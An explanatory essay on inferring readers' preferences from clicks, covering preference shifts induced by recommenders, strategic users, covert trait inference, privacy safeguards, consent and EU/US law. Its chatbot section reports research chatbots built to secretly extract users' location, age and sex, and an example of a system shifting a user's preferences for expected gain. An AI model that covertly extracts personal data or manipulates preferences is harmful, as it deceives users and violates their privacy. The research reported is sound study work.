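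Some evidence for surveys doesn't depend on trusting what people say. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in a ranking can improve user retention. If people keep coming back to a feed that follows their answers, the answers probably contain information that quick clicks don't. But platforms also have commercial reasons to want people to return, and people can return out of habit as well as satisfaction.

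### Telling preferences from mistakes

Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that a person's reflective preferences are her real ones, because no amount of click data could have shown it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A person's behaviour results from her reward function and what they call a planner, which is whatever turns her rewards into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

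Take a reader who opens a celebrity story every night. At least three explanations fit:

- She enjoys celebrity stories and is good at choosing what she enjoys.
- She dislikes them and reliably chooses what she dislikes.
- She doesn't care what she reads and opens them out of habit.

An observer can fill in the details of the last two explanations, absurd as they sound, so that each predicts the same clicks as the first on every page the site could show. Watching how she responds to new links therefore can't show which explanation is right. This makes the ambiguity worse than the one about the index page, where a new link could reveal more about a reader who plans well.

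A small version of the problem appears in the exponential response model, in which the chance of choosing item x is proportional to e^(λu(x)). Reversing the signs of λ and every utility leaves λu(x) unchanged, so every probability stays the same. We therefore can't tell from the data whether a person tends to choose what she likes or what she hates. The model implies that she tends to choose what she likes only because its designer assumed that λ is positive.

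Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour isn't enough to show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. A program that already describes all her behaviour needs only a few more instructions to add that she wants nothing, or that she wants to do exactly what she does. They prove that such explanations are close to the shortest possible in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little length, so simplicity can't rule out the explanation that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want.

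They argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the buyers would have to include the sizes of these effects. Even if the argument doesn't hold in general, the reversed explanation shows that simplicity doesn't solve the problem.

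To infer preferences from behaviour, a designer needs to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. One such assumption is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Another is that their mistakes take a particular form, such as giving too much weight to the present. A program can then estimate the size of that bias along with the preferences. A designer could also assume that people choose better when rested, or when they have seen all the options. People regularly make judgements like these about one another and often agree, which suggests that they share many assumptions.

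Changing the interface helps once a designer has made such assumptions. Suppose a user watches six clips when the next one plays automatically and two when she has to press a button. If we assume that autoplay doesn't change what a clip is worth to her, at least one of those numbers must differ from what she would choose on reflection. We need another assumption to decide which, perhaps that pressing a button makes her think. That assumption would be wrong for someone who finds pressing buttons painful and would gladly have watched all six.

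More clicks won't show which explanation of users' behaviour is right if the competing explanations predict those clicks equally well. Survey answers are also behaviour, so they help only if we assume that people answer more or less sincerely. The designer can at least write the assumptions down and check whether the conclusion changes under reasonable alternatives. If autoplay looks good under one assumption and bad under another that is equally plausible, the designer can't tell from the clicks whether it is good.

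### When a test changes what it measures

If repeated tests make a reader start to like long reporting, or tire of it, the site's operators might measure her new preference accurately but wrongly assume she had it before the tests.

Training can lead a recommender system to change its users' tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content is available for them. A system trained to increase engagement over a long period can therefore score well by shifting people towards those tastes. Ordinary engagement measures wouldn't reveal a problem, because people would be clicking on what they had come to like.

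Carroll and colleagues propose estimating such shifts before a new recommender goes live. They train a neural network on past sessions to predict how a user's preferences will change as she sees and chooses items. They then simulate the new recommender and compare the preferences it produces with a baseline they call "safe shifts". One possible baseline is how her tastes would have changed if she had seen items chosen at random. The difference is

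D = Σ_t E[u_t · x_t − u_t^safe · x_t],

where x_t describes the item she chooses at step t, u_t is her preferences at that point, and u_t^safe is the preferences she would have had under the baseline. Suppose that after a month of celebrity stories she values each one at 0.8, but would have valued it at 0.3 after a month of random items. Each story she opens then adds 0.5 to D, whereas a measure of engagement would credit the recommender with the whole 0.8.

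Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences changed according to an existing model. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' tastes towards a single point. One trained only to please them at each step did the same to a lesser degree. On their measure, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-term one, which scored 40% worse than a version trained with a penalty for shifting preferences. The results show that the method can detect shifts when the simulation contains them. The researchers say that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind happens in practice.

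Trying to satisfy the user's own preferences doesn't fully remove the danger. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that is unsure whether a person would keep her old preferences after it changed her behaviour. Suppose, for example, that leaving her alone is worth 10 to her. Changing her behaviour is worth 8 if she keeps her old preferences, which the system thinks is 95% likely, and 100 if she doesn't. The expected value of changing her behaviour is 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 100 = 12.6, which is more than 10, so the system changes it, although this will probably leave her worse off.

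Real data rarely show whether a system has discovered a taste or created one. Luo and colleagues think the celebrity bedtime reminders revealed an interest that the short-video platform had missed, but several weeks of altered recommendations could also have created that interest.

The news site could put a long article at the top of the page once for some readers and twenty times for others, choosing at random, and then show everyone the same page a month later. If the readers with twenty exposures open long articles more often, the tests themselves had an effect. That effect might be harmless, since a reader who discovers that she enjoys long reporting has also changed. Neither this experiment nor the penalty that Carroll and colleagues propose can distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, and they accept that their penalty will count some harmless changes as suspect. Keeping tests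 short is a simpler precaution, but the site would learn less from each one.

### Users who choose their clicks carefully

When the reader reacts to a story, she may also be thinking about the stories she will get tomorrow. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) surveyed participants after an experiment with a custom music player, and nearly half said they adapt their behaviour to influence what real platforms recommend. Some said they ignore content they like so that they won't get too much of it.

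That can badly mislead a response model. Suppose a reader who likes gossip opens a gossip story on half her visits, a reader who doesn't like it opens one on a tenth, and the site starts with even odds. After ten visits without an opening, the site's estimate of the chance that she likes gossip falls to about 0.3%. But if the model assumes that half the readers who like gossip never open it, because they know how that would change their front page, the same ten visits raise the estimate from 50% to 59%. It rises because readers who are merely uninterested would occasionally open a gossip story, so ten visits without one are more likely to come from someone who deliberately avoids them.

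Yet the site might still serve her well by acting on its mistaken inference. She likes gossip but doesn't want a page full of it, and a site that infers she dislikes it will leave it out. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) analyses a similar case mathematically. A user enjoys a few comedy videos unlike the rest of what she watches, but avoids clicking on them so that the platform won't misjudge her. In this example, both she and the platform do better than if she had clicked on everything she liked. Trouble is more likely when the site reuses the inference for another purpose, such as removing comedy from her search results, or when it changes its algorithm and her old habits no longer have the effect she intended.

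Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) expects most users not to behave strategically, because few will think much about how the system works. It also suggests that people may sometimes give false answers to questions about their preferences, for example to help a favourite creator. The survey result doesn't necessarily contradict the first point, because someone who once skipped a song to protect her recommendations could truthfully say that she adapts her behaviour, even if she doesn't think about it on most days. For a response model, how often people adapt their behaviour matters more than how many have ever done so.

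A site could measure how much readers avoid clicking on things to control their recommendations. It would tell a random half of readers that today's clicks won't affect future recommendations, and keep that promise. If those readers open noticeably more gossip than the others, clicks on ordinary days understate how much people enjoy it. Some readers may not believe the promise, so the test would probably underestimate the effect. A button for "I liked this, but don't show me more" would give readers less reason to avoid clicking. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* predicts that people will have less reason to manipulate a system if they can tell it what they prefer and it explains its recommendations.

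### Errors that affect some people more than others

A response model fitted to everyone mostly describes the majority. In an earlier example, readers who opened a long article stayed more than five minutes with probability 0.7 if they preferred long articles and 0.2 if they didn't. For someone who reads slowly, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.6, because she needs more time to find out that the article isn't for her. If the site starts from even odds, a long stay should raise the probability it gives to her preferring long articles to 61%. If it uses the majority's numbers, it gets 78% instead, and the error grows each time she visits.

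Assistive software can cause the opposite error, where a site misses interest that a user does have. Someone who uses a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, may move between headings with the keyboard and never hover over a picture. If the site counts hovering as a sign of interest, it will record very little interest from her. The correction for position may also be wrong for her, since the site estimated it from people who scan the page by eye.

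Average accuracy can hide poor predictions for a small group. If the site predicts correctly 80% of the time for most readers but only 55% of the time for the 5% who read slowly, its overall accuracy is still about 79%. The site needs to check the groups separately, but that requires knowing who is in each group, which raises privacy problems.

These examples about reading speed and screen readers are hypothetical, but Epstein and colleagues measured a difference between political groups. The values that X promoted had an average correlation of −0.23 with those of Democrats and −0.04 with those of Republicans. When they repeated the study, they found a similar gap, with correlations of −0.20 and +0.04. They suggest that Democrats reply more often to posts they disagree with and that X then shows them more of these posts, but they say this still needs to be tested in an experiment. The results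 show that one ranking can fit two large groups quite differently, though they don't measure how large the errors are for people with disabilities.

Algorithms trained on fast choices may also learn more prejudice than those trained on slow ones. Milli and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Agan and colleagues argued that algorithms trained on quick, automatic behaviour reproduce automatic biases. On Facebook, ranking by engagement showed people more content from others of their own race or religion, while ranking by stated preferences reduced this. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for politics, where ranking by stated preferences removed posts from the other side. They suggest people may favour their own political side deliberately as well as automatically. Slowing people down may therefore reduce some biases but not others, so a site would have to check each kind separately.

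### A procedure for checking

No single test covers all these failures, but a site can combine four tests. Before running them, it should decide what result would count against its inference, because it will be tempting to explain away a bad result afterwards.

A site can check whether its estimates of users' preferences depend on the interface by comparing two versions of it. The site randomly assigns each user's visits to versions that differ in something that shouldn't affect what the user wants, such as whether videos play automatically, and estimates the user's preferences separately from each version. Since the estimates will differ somewhat by chance, the site also needs to compare estimates from two halves of the data from the same version. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.7 within a version but only 0.4 between versions, and the gap is too large to be chance, the site should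 reject the inference because its estimates depend partly on the interface. Agreement between versions is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since both versions might encourage the same impulse.

A few days later, readers see a random selection of the site's stories, including some they skipped, and say whether they would want to be shown stories like these. The delay gives the impulse time to pass, but readers will also have forgotten some of what they read. The inference fails if the inferred preferences predict the answers no better than each story's general popularity does, or if readers give lower ratings to the stories they were inferred to value most.

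A small survey could easily miss a real problem. The site would need about 480 independent ratings of each feed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations between them, and about 4,400 of each for a difference of 0.06. Ratings from the same person aren't independent, so the site would need more than this.

Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest looking at how satisfaction changes with the length of a visit. With the gossip clips in the table above, a visit of three items is worth 2.2 on average and a visit of ten is worth −1.5. If satisfaction rises and then falls like this, long visits are a bad sign. With the padded tutorial, longer visits are always worth slightly more than shorter ones, so the site would find the problem only by comparing the tutorial with something better.

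A site can check whether its tests change what readers want by never showing the experimental changes to a random group of them. After a few months, it gives everyone the same page for a week and compares what the two groups open and what they say they want. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the site can't claim that its tests only measured existing preferences. If they don't, any lasting effect was probably too small to detect with a group of that size. The comparison can miss effects on what writers produce, because if the tests lead reporters to write more gossip, both groups will see it.

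Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing the length of visits with the number of people who visit. If visits get longer while fewer people come, compared with a group that didn't get the change, the site should stop treating the extra time as evidence of value. Suppose a change raises the average visit from two items to five, but daily visitors fall from 1,000 to 600. Total use rises from 2,000 items to 3,000, so a site that looked only at totals or at the remaining visitors would count the change as a success.

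The site can also ask people how long they had meant to stay. If readers wanted two clips and watched five, they watched three more than they wanted. In the model, p/(1 − p) is then 3, so p is 0.75, the figure for the gossip clips. A rise in unwanted time would count against the inference, but a fall wouldn't be enough to confirm it, because people who have given up on the site also spend no unwanted time there.

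## Protecting privacy and obtaining consent

A site that can find out whether a reader prefers long articles can use the same method to find out whether she has diabetes. It replaces the two utility functions in Bayes' rule with the hypotheses "has diabetes" and "doesn't have diabetes", then looks for a change to the page that would make people with diabetes react differently from people without it.

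### Finding out what someone never disclosed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of readers have diabetes. When a story about insulin prices is at the top of the page, readers with diabetes open it on 40% of visits and other readers on 5%. If a reader opens it, the probability that she has diabetes rises from 10% to 47%. If she opens a second story of the same kind, the probability rises to 88%, assuming the two choices are independent given whether she has diabetes.

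A site that only logs clicks has to wait for such stories to appear in the news and for her to notice them. A site that chooses its stories for this purpose could reach 88% in two visits. She would see an ordinary front page, so she couldn't refuse to answer. Some people avoid certain clicks to control their recommendations, but this works less well here because she doesn't know which story is the test.

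Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013), in *Recommending with an Agenda*, showed that a film recommender could infer a trait a new user had not disclosed while appearing to learn her taste. Recommenders often ask new users to rate a few films. Theirs first used ratings from people who had disclosed the trait to learn how differently the two groups it defines rate each film, after allowing for individual taste. It then asked each new user to rate the film whose rating would leave it least likely to guess her trait wrongly, so each request was also a hidden query about her. This again selects queries by their expected value of information, with value measured by whether the guess about the trait is correct.

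They tested the method on existing ratings from two film sites and on 992 Americans' ratings of 50 television shows. The traits were sex, age group, and political party (Democrat or Republican). After ten questions, the method was 3 to 20% more accurate than the alternatives, depending on the data. The quality of the recommendations hardly changed, so users would have had no reason to suspect anything. On two of the five tests, a fixed list of the films that most divided the groups did about as well as choosing each film based on earlier answers.

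The software could only query people about films they had already rated, which makes the test somewhat artificial. With complete rating histories, the method could tell a random man from a random woman 83% of the time on one film site but only 65% on the other. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on either site.

Outsiders can sometimes run such tests too. Korolova (2011), in *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads*, studied Facebook's advertising system, which let advertisers target users by details they had hidden from the public. By aiming ads very narrowly, she spent a few cents and correctly inferred the age of a friend who had hidden it from everyone. She also inferred the sexual orientation of someone who had shared it only with friends. Neither person had to click on anything, because the advertiser's reports showed whether Facebook had displayed the ad.

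Korolova's other method was an implicit query. If an ad about a particular problem reaches only one person and she clicks on it, the advertiser has evidence that the problem concerns her. For ethical reasons, Korolova tried this only with harmless topics, such as whether someone was hiring. Her experiments therefore show that the method was feasible, but not how often a click would have led to a correct conclusion. A week after she reported her findings to Facebook, the company began discouraging ads aimed at fewer than about 20 people. She thought a determined attacker could still get around this, and in a 2018 follow-up Faizullabhoy and Korolova showed that Facebook's advertising tools still allowed privacy violations.

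The ads that someone sees can reveal private information about her even if she never reacts to them. For *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), researchers gave a language model the ads that Australian users had been shown. The model identified the party a user preferred 41.6% of the time, much more often than guesses based on national statistics did. It was still wrong about most users, so it would be unreliable for profiling any one person.

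### Chatbots that infer and chatbots that ask

A chatbot can vary its remarks as freely as a website can vary its front page, and a typed reply reveals more about the user than a click does. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) first measured how much language models could infer from people's existing writing. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and labelled eight personal attributes by hand, including age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%). The labels were the researchers' own judgements, and the test used only those they felt quite certain about. The scores therefore show how often the model agreed with careful human readers, who may sometimes have been wrong about the person.

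Staab and colleagues then built a chatbot that made pleasant conversation while secretly trying to find out users' location, age and sex. They thought it would be unethical to try this on real people, so GPT-4 also played the users, with instructions not to reveal those facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed correctly 59% of the time. It was right about location in 60% of cases and about sex in 68%, but the location result is more impressive because there are far more possible answers.

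A simulated user may reveal personal information more or less readily than a person would. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan and Such, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 people. Chatbots that the researchers designed to extract personal details obtained significantly more of them than ordinary chatbots did. The most effective strategies drew on the social side of privacy and kept users' sense of risk low, so people probably can't protect themselves by noticing when a conversation feels intrusive.

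### What each safeguard protects against

The site could ban certain traits from its model, so that it never calculates the probability that a reader has diabetes. This self-imposed limit would rule out some useful tests, such as using the insulin story to find out whether she likes health reporting. The site's other estimates could also still give clues to a banned trait. Suppose half the readers are graduates, and 60% of graduates prefer long articles, compared with 40% of other readers. Once the site is 91% sure that a reader prefers long articles, anyone who sees that estimate can put the chance that she is a graduate at 58%. This clue alone can never raise the chance above 60%, but clues from several preferences can together raise it much further.

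*Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning* (2019) uses a second model that is trained to recover the private attribute from the recommender. Training penalises the recommender whenever the second model succeeds. A stronger model might still recover the attribute from clues that the second model missed.

Removing names, places and ages from text is another partial measure. When Staab and colleagues did this with a commercial tool, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring the writer's location fell from about 86% to 55%. For the attributes people found easiest to infer, accuracy fell from 85% to 44%, but for the hardest it fell only from 69% to 62%. The tool deletes the word "Melbourne" but leaves local slang and habits that can still reveal where the writer lives.

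Keeping the belief on the reader's device protects her more strongly against the operator. The site sends everyone the same articles and response model, and software on the device arranges the page, records what she does and updates the belief. The site could estimate the response model from volunteers, but it could not learn from everyone else, and readers would have to download articles they never open. If the device fetches each article only when she clicks on it, the operator still sees the click. She also has to trust the operator's software to do what the operator claims. Korolova described proposals to choose ads on the user's device, but thought them unlikely to be adopted soon because advertising companies would have to give up control.

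Deleting records quickly mainly protects against people who might obtain them later, such as hackers or a new owner. The operator can still draw a conclusion on the day of the click, and deleting the click achieves little if the site keeps that conclusion. If a reader visits every day, keeping 30 days of records instead of a year's makes the margin of error on her click rate about 3.5 times as large. The loss of precision matters less if her tastes change, because old clicks would then be less useful.

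### Adding noise to one click

Differential privacy limits how much the output of a calculation can depend on any one person's data. A procedure M, which must include some randomness, is ε-differentially private if

Pr(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ O)

for every set of outputs O and any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can tell from the output what her data were.

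The simplest version is randomised response, which began as a way to ask embarrassing survey questions. To report whether the reader clicked, her device tosses a coin. On heads, it reports the truth. On tails, it tosses again and reports "click" for heads and "no click" for tails, whatever she did. The report is true with probability 3/4. A "click" report is three times as likely if she clicked as if she didn't, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

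With the insulin story, a reported click raises the probability that she has diabetes from 10% to 15%, instead of to 47%. No story could raise it above 25%, because one report can't multiply the odds by more than three. Differential privacy therefore gives some protection even against a change designed to expose her.

This protection also gives the site worse information about harmless preferences. In the earlier example, a reader clicked the long article in the top slot with probability 0.54 if she preferred long articles and 0.18 if she preferred short ones. With the protection, the probabilities of a reported click are 0.52 and 0.34. A reported click then raises the site's estimate of the probability that she prefers long articles from 50% to only 60%, instead of 75%. The value of the test falls from 0.18 to 0.09, which is less than the 0.12 she loses by seeing the worse page, so the test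 is no longer worth running.

Randomised response works better for learning about readers in general. If the devices report clicks on 43% of visits, the site can work out that the true rate is (0.43 − 0.25)/0.5 = 36%. It needs just over four times as many readers as it would with the true clicks to estimate this rate equally precisely. A large site could therefore fit its response model to noisy reports, but would struggle to learn one reader's taste from them.

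Repeated reports weaken the guarantee because their values of ε add up. After ten reports, the limit on the change in the odds rises from a factor of 3 to a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Keeping the total ε at ln 3 over ten reports would limit each report's probability of being true to about 53%, and each test would then be worth about 0.01.

This version protects the reader from the operator, as long as the device adds the noise and the server has no other way to record the click. A company can instead collect the true clicks and add noise to the statistics it publishes. That usually loses much less accuracy, but it protects the reader only from outsiders.

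### Consent to being tested

Even if a site keeps a reader's data safe, she may object to being tested. The best-known dispute began in 2014, when Kramer and colleagues reported an experiment on nearly 700,000 Facebook users. Facebook had reduced the number of positive or negative posts in people's feeds. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive and more negative posts, and those who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The effects were tiny, at most about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. The experiment measured influence rather than preferences, but as in an implicit query, Facebook changed what people saw and recorded their reactions without telling them.

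Kramer and colleagues treated users' agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* questions whether users had consented or could opt out, and says the experiment manipulated and harmed them. It also cites the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, who considers the study acceptable and wants more like it. The average effect was small, so serious harm to a typical user is unlikely, but users who were already depressed may still have been harmed. Few people who accept a general data policy would expect a company to try to alter their mood.

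Meyer argues that companies change their products all the time, usually without knowing the effects. If Facebook had shown everyone fewer positive posts, it would have exposed more people to the same risk and learned less. In her slides *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer (2019) argues that organisations with captive audiences often have an ethical duty to experiment to find out what their policies do.

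*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People often approved of giving everyone policy A, or everyone policy B, but disapproved of a randomised comparison of the two. Similarly, readers of the news site might accept either of two front pages but object to being assigned one at random.

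Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that the statistical analysis was at fault. In their own research, people had disliked an experiment no more than they disliked its worse option. Suppose half of the readers rate page A at 5 and page B at 2, and the other half do the opposite. Each page averages 3.5. If everyone rates the experiment at 2, the same as the page they like less, it looks much less popular than either page, although nobody objects to the experiment itself. Dietvorst and colleagues tested seven of the original paper's nine scenarios, and with a corrected analysis the effect disappeared in all seven.

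Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, had the same people judge two policies and an experiment comparing them. They report that people can object to the experiment even when they approve of both policies. It is less clear how general this is. Mazar and colleagues (2023) replicated the original finding but failed to extend it in six modified versions, and concluded that it doesn't generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, point out that the modified versions changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Whether or not the finding generalises, a site can't assume that readers who would accept each version of a page would also accept a test comparing them.

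The argument that untested changes are no safer than tested ones is strongest for A/B tests between two pages that a site might reasonably adopt for everyone. It is weaker for implicit queries, because a site may put a long article at the top for one visit just to see what one reader does, with no intention of keeping it there. The site then stores what it learns about her, whereas from an A/B test it can learn only which page works better. A site that justifies implicit queries by the benefits of testing should show that the reader benefits from what it learns about her.

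Asking for consent just before each test would spoil it, because a reader who knows that a long article is a test may open it out of curiosity. The site could instead ask her once for permission to run a particular kind of test, then list the tests for her to see afterwards. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* considers the risk of ordinary A/B tests on social media minimal, but for sensitive or deceptive experiments it suggests using a website that the researchers control, where they can get consent or explain the study afterwards. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* argues for involving users in the ethical decisions. However the site asks for consent, it will have fewer readers to learn from, and those who agree may behave differently from those who refuse.

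### European law

In the European Union, a site usually needs consent before it stores or reads information, such as a cookie, on someone's device. According to guidelines from CNIL, the French data protection authority, this rule comes from the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines what counts as consent. CNIL exempts some tools for measuring a site's audience. The exemption can cover clicks, scrolling and time spent on a page, which are the data implicit queries use.

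The consent exemption for audience measurement doesn't cover implicit queries. CNIL's *Outil d'auto-évaluation* (2025), a self-assessment guide for suppliers of measurement tools, excludes dividing users into groups to show them different content, even at random, which rules out A/B tests. It also requires the tool to produce only anonymous statistics and never to follow a single user's path, so a query used to learn one reader's preferences fails both conditions. A site can't claim the exemption by arguing that it needs the test to make money, because under the guide economic necessity doesn't make a measurement "strictly necessary".

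CNIL's older page, *Use analytics on your websites and applications* (2020), instead lists A/B testing among the exempt purposes. Both documents are guidance that a court could disagree with, but a site that relies on the 2020 page would be taking a risk. Other EU countries may apply the directive differently.

Where a site does need consent for trackers, CNIL (2026) says in its consolidated recommendation that the site must explain their purposes before offering the choice. "Improving your experience" would be a poor description of a test designed to find out what someone likes. Session replay tools record mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and typing so that a site can play back a visit. CNIL (2026) warns in a draft recommendation that these tools can lead to permanent tracking. People who used Claypool and colleagues' recording browser at least knew they were in a study, since they had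 to rate each page.

The GDPR also applies to what the site infers about a user's preferences. Article 4 defines profiling as the automated evaluation of someone's personal aspects, including preferences and interests. The site needs a legal basis for this, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the user's rights don't outweigh. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions only if they have legal or similarly significant effects, which the order of a front page will rarely have.

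The rules are much stricter for data about health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing such data without explicit consent or another listed exception. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly. An estimate that a reader has diabetes could therefore fall under Article 9 even if she never mentioned it. The court didn't say how probable an inference has to be, so a site would be unwise to assume that a probability of 47% is too low.

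The Digital Services Act adds duties for online platforms, such as social networks, that publish what their users post. A news site that publishes only its own articles is generally not a platform, even if readers can comment. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and the largest ones must offer a version of those recommendations that doesn't use profiling. Article 25 bans platform interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, except where the GDPR or consumer law already covers the practice.

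Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Moving an article for one visit is very unlikely to fall under the ban, but a chatbot might if it discovers someone's gambling problem through friendly conversation and then steers them to a casino.

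In November 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the cookie rules. Those that concern personal data would move into the GDPR, and sites could measure their own audience without consent. This exemption would cover only aggregated information, so under the proposed wording a site would still need consent to use a tracker to learn one reader's preferences.

### American law

The main federal rule for companies in the United States is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. A site could break this rule by inferring something about its readers' health after promising not to. A separate law generally requires sites to get a parent's permission before collecting personal information from children under 13.

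Federal research rules, known as the Common Rule, usually require informed consent, but they mainly cover research that the government conducts or funds. They normally don't cover a company that tests its own website with its own money, and they didn't cover Facebook's experiment on its users' feeds.

California's privacy law goes further than federal law by counting inferences as personal information if a business draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences or characteristics. Californians can ask larger businesses to show them these inferences, including those the business produced itself, and can limit some uses of sensitive information.

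### A checklist for one change

Suppose the news site wants to put a long article at the top of the page on one visit in ten, chosen at random, for a month. It would use each reader's clicks and reading time to estimate whether she prefers long articles. Before it starts, its staff could work through these checks:

1. **Purpose.** Write down which decision depends on the result. Here, it is whether to give her more long articles. If no result would change her page, don't run the test.
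2. **Sensitive traits.** Ask who would be especially likely to open each article. An investigation into road repairs is suitable, but one into abortion clinics isn't. The site could also set a limit, such as excluding any article that one group is more than 1.5 times as likely to open as another.
3. **Harm.** Check what the article would displace. Flood warnings and election information should stay where they are.
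4. **Alternatives.** Consider whether a question in the settings menu, or a belief stored on the reader's device, would do the job.
5. **Consent.** Tell readers, before setting any tracker, that the site sometimes rearranges their page to learn which articles they prefer. Make refusing as easy as agreeing, and give those who refuse the normal page. Leave out accounts known to belong to children.
6. **Data.** Record whether she opened the article and whether she stayed for more than five minutes, but not her mouse movements. Delete the visit records after 30 days, and set a date for deleting the estimate too.
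7. **Reuse.** Keep the estimate away from advertisers and from any other part of the business that readers haven't agreed to.
8. **Correction.** Show her the estimate, the tests behind it, and a button to change or delete it.
9. **Stopping.** Name someone who can end the test early, and decide in advance what number of complaints or withdrawals would be enough.
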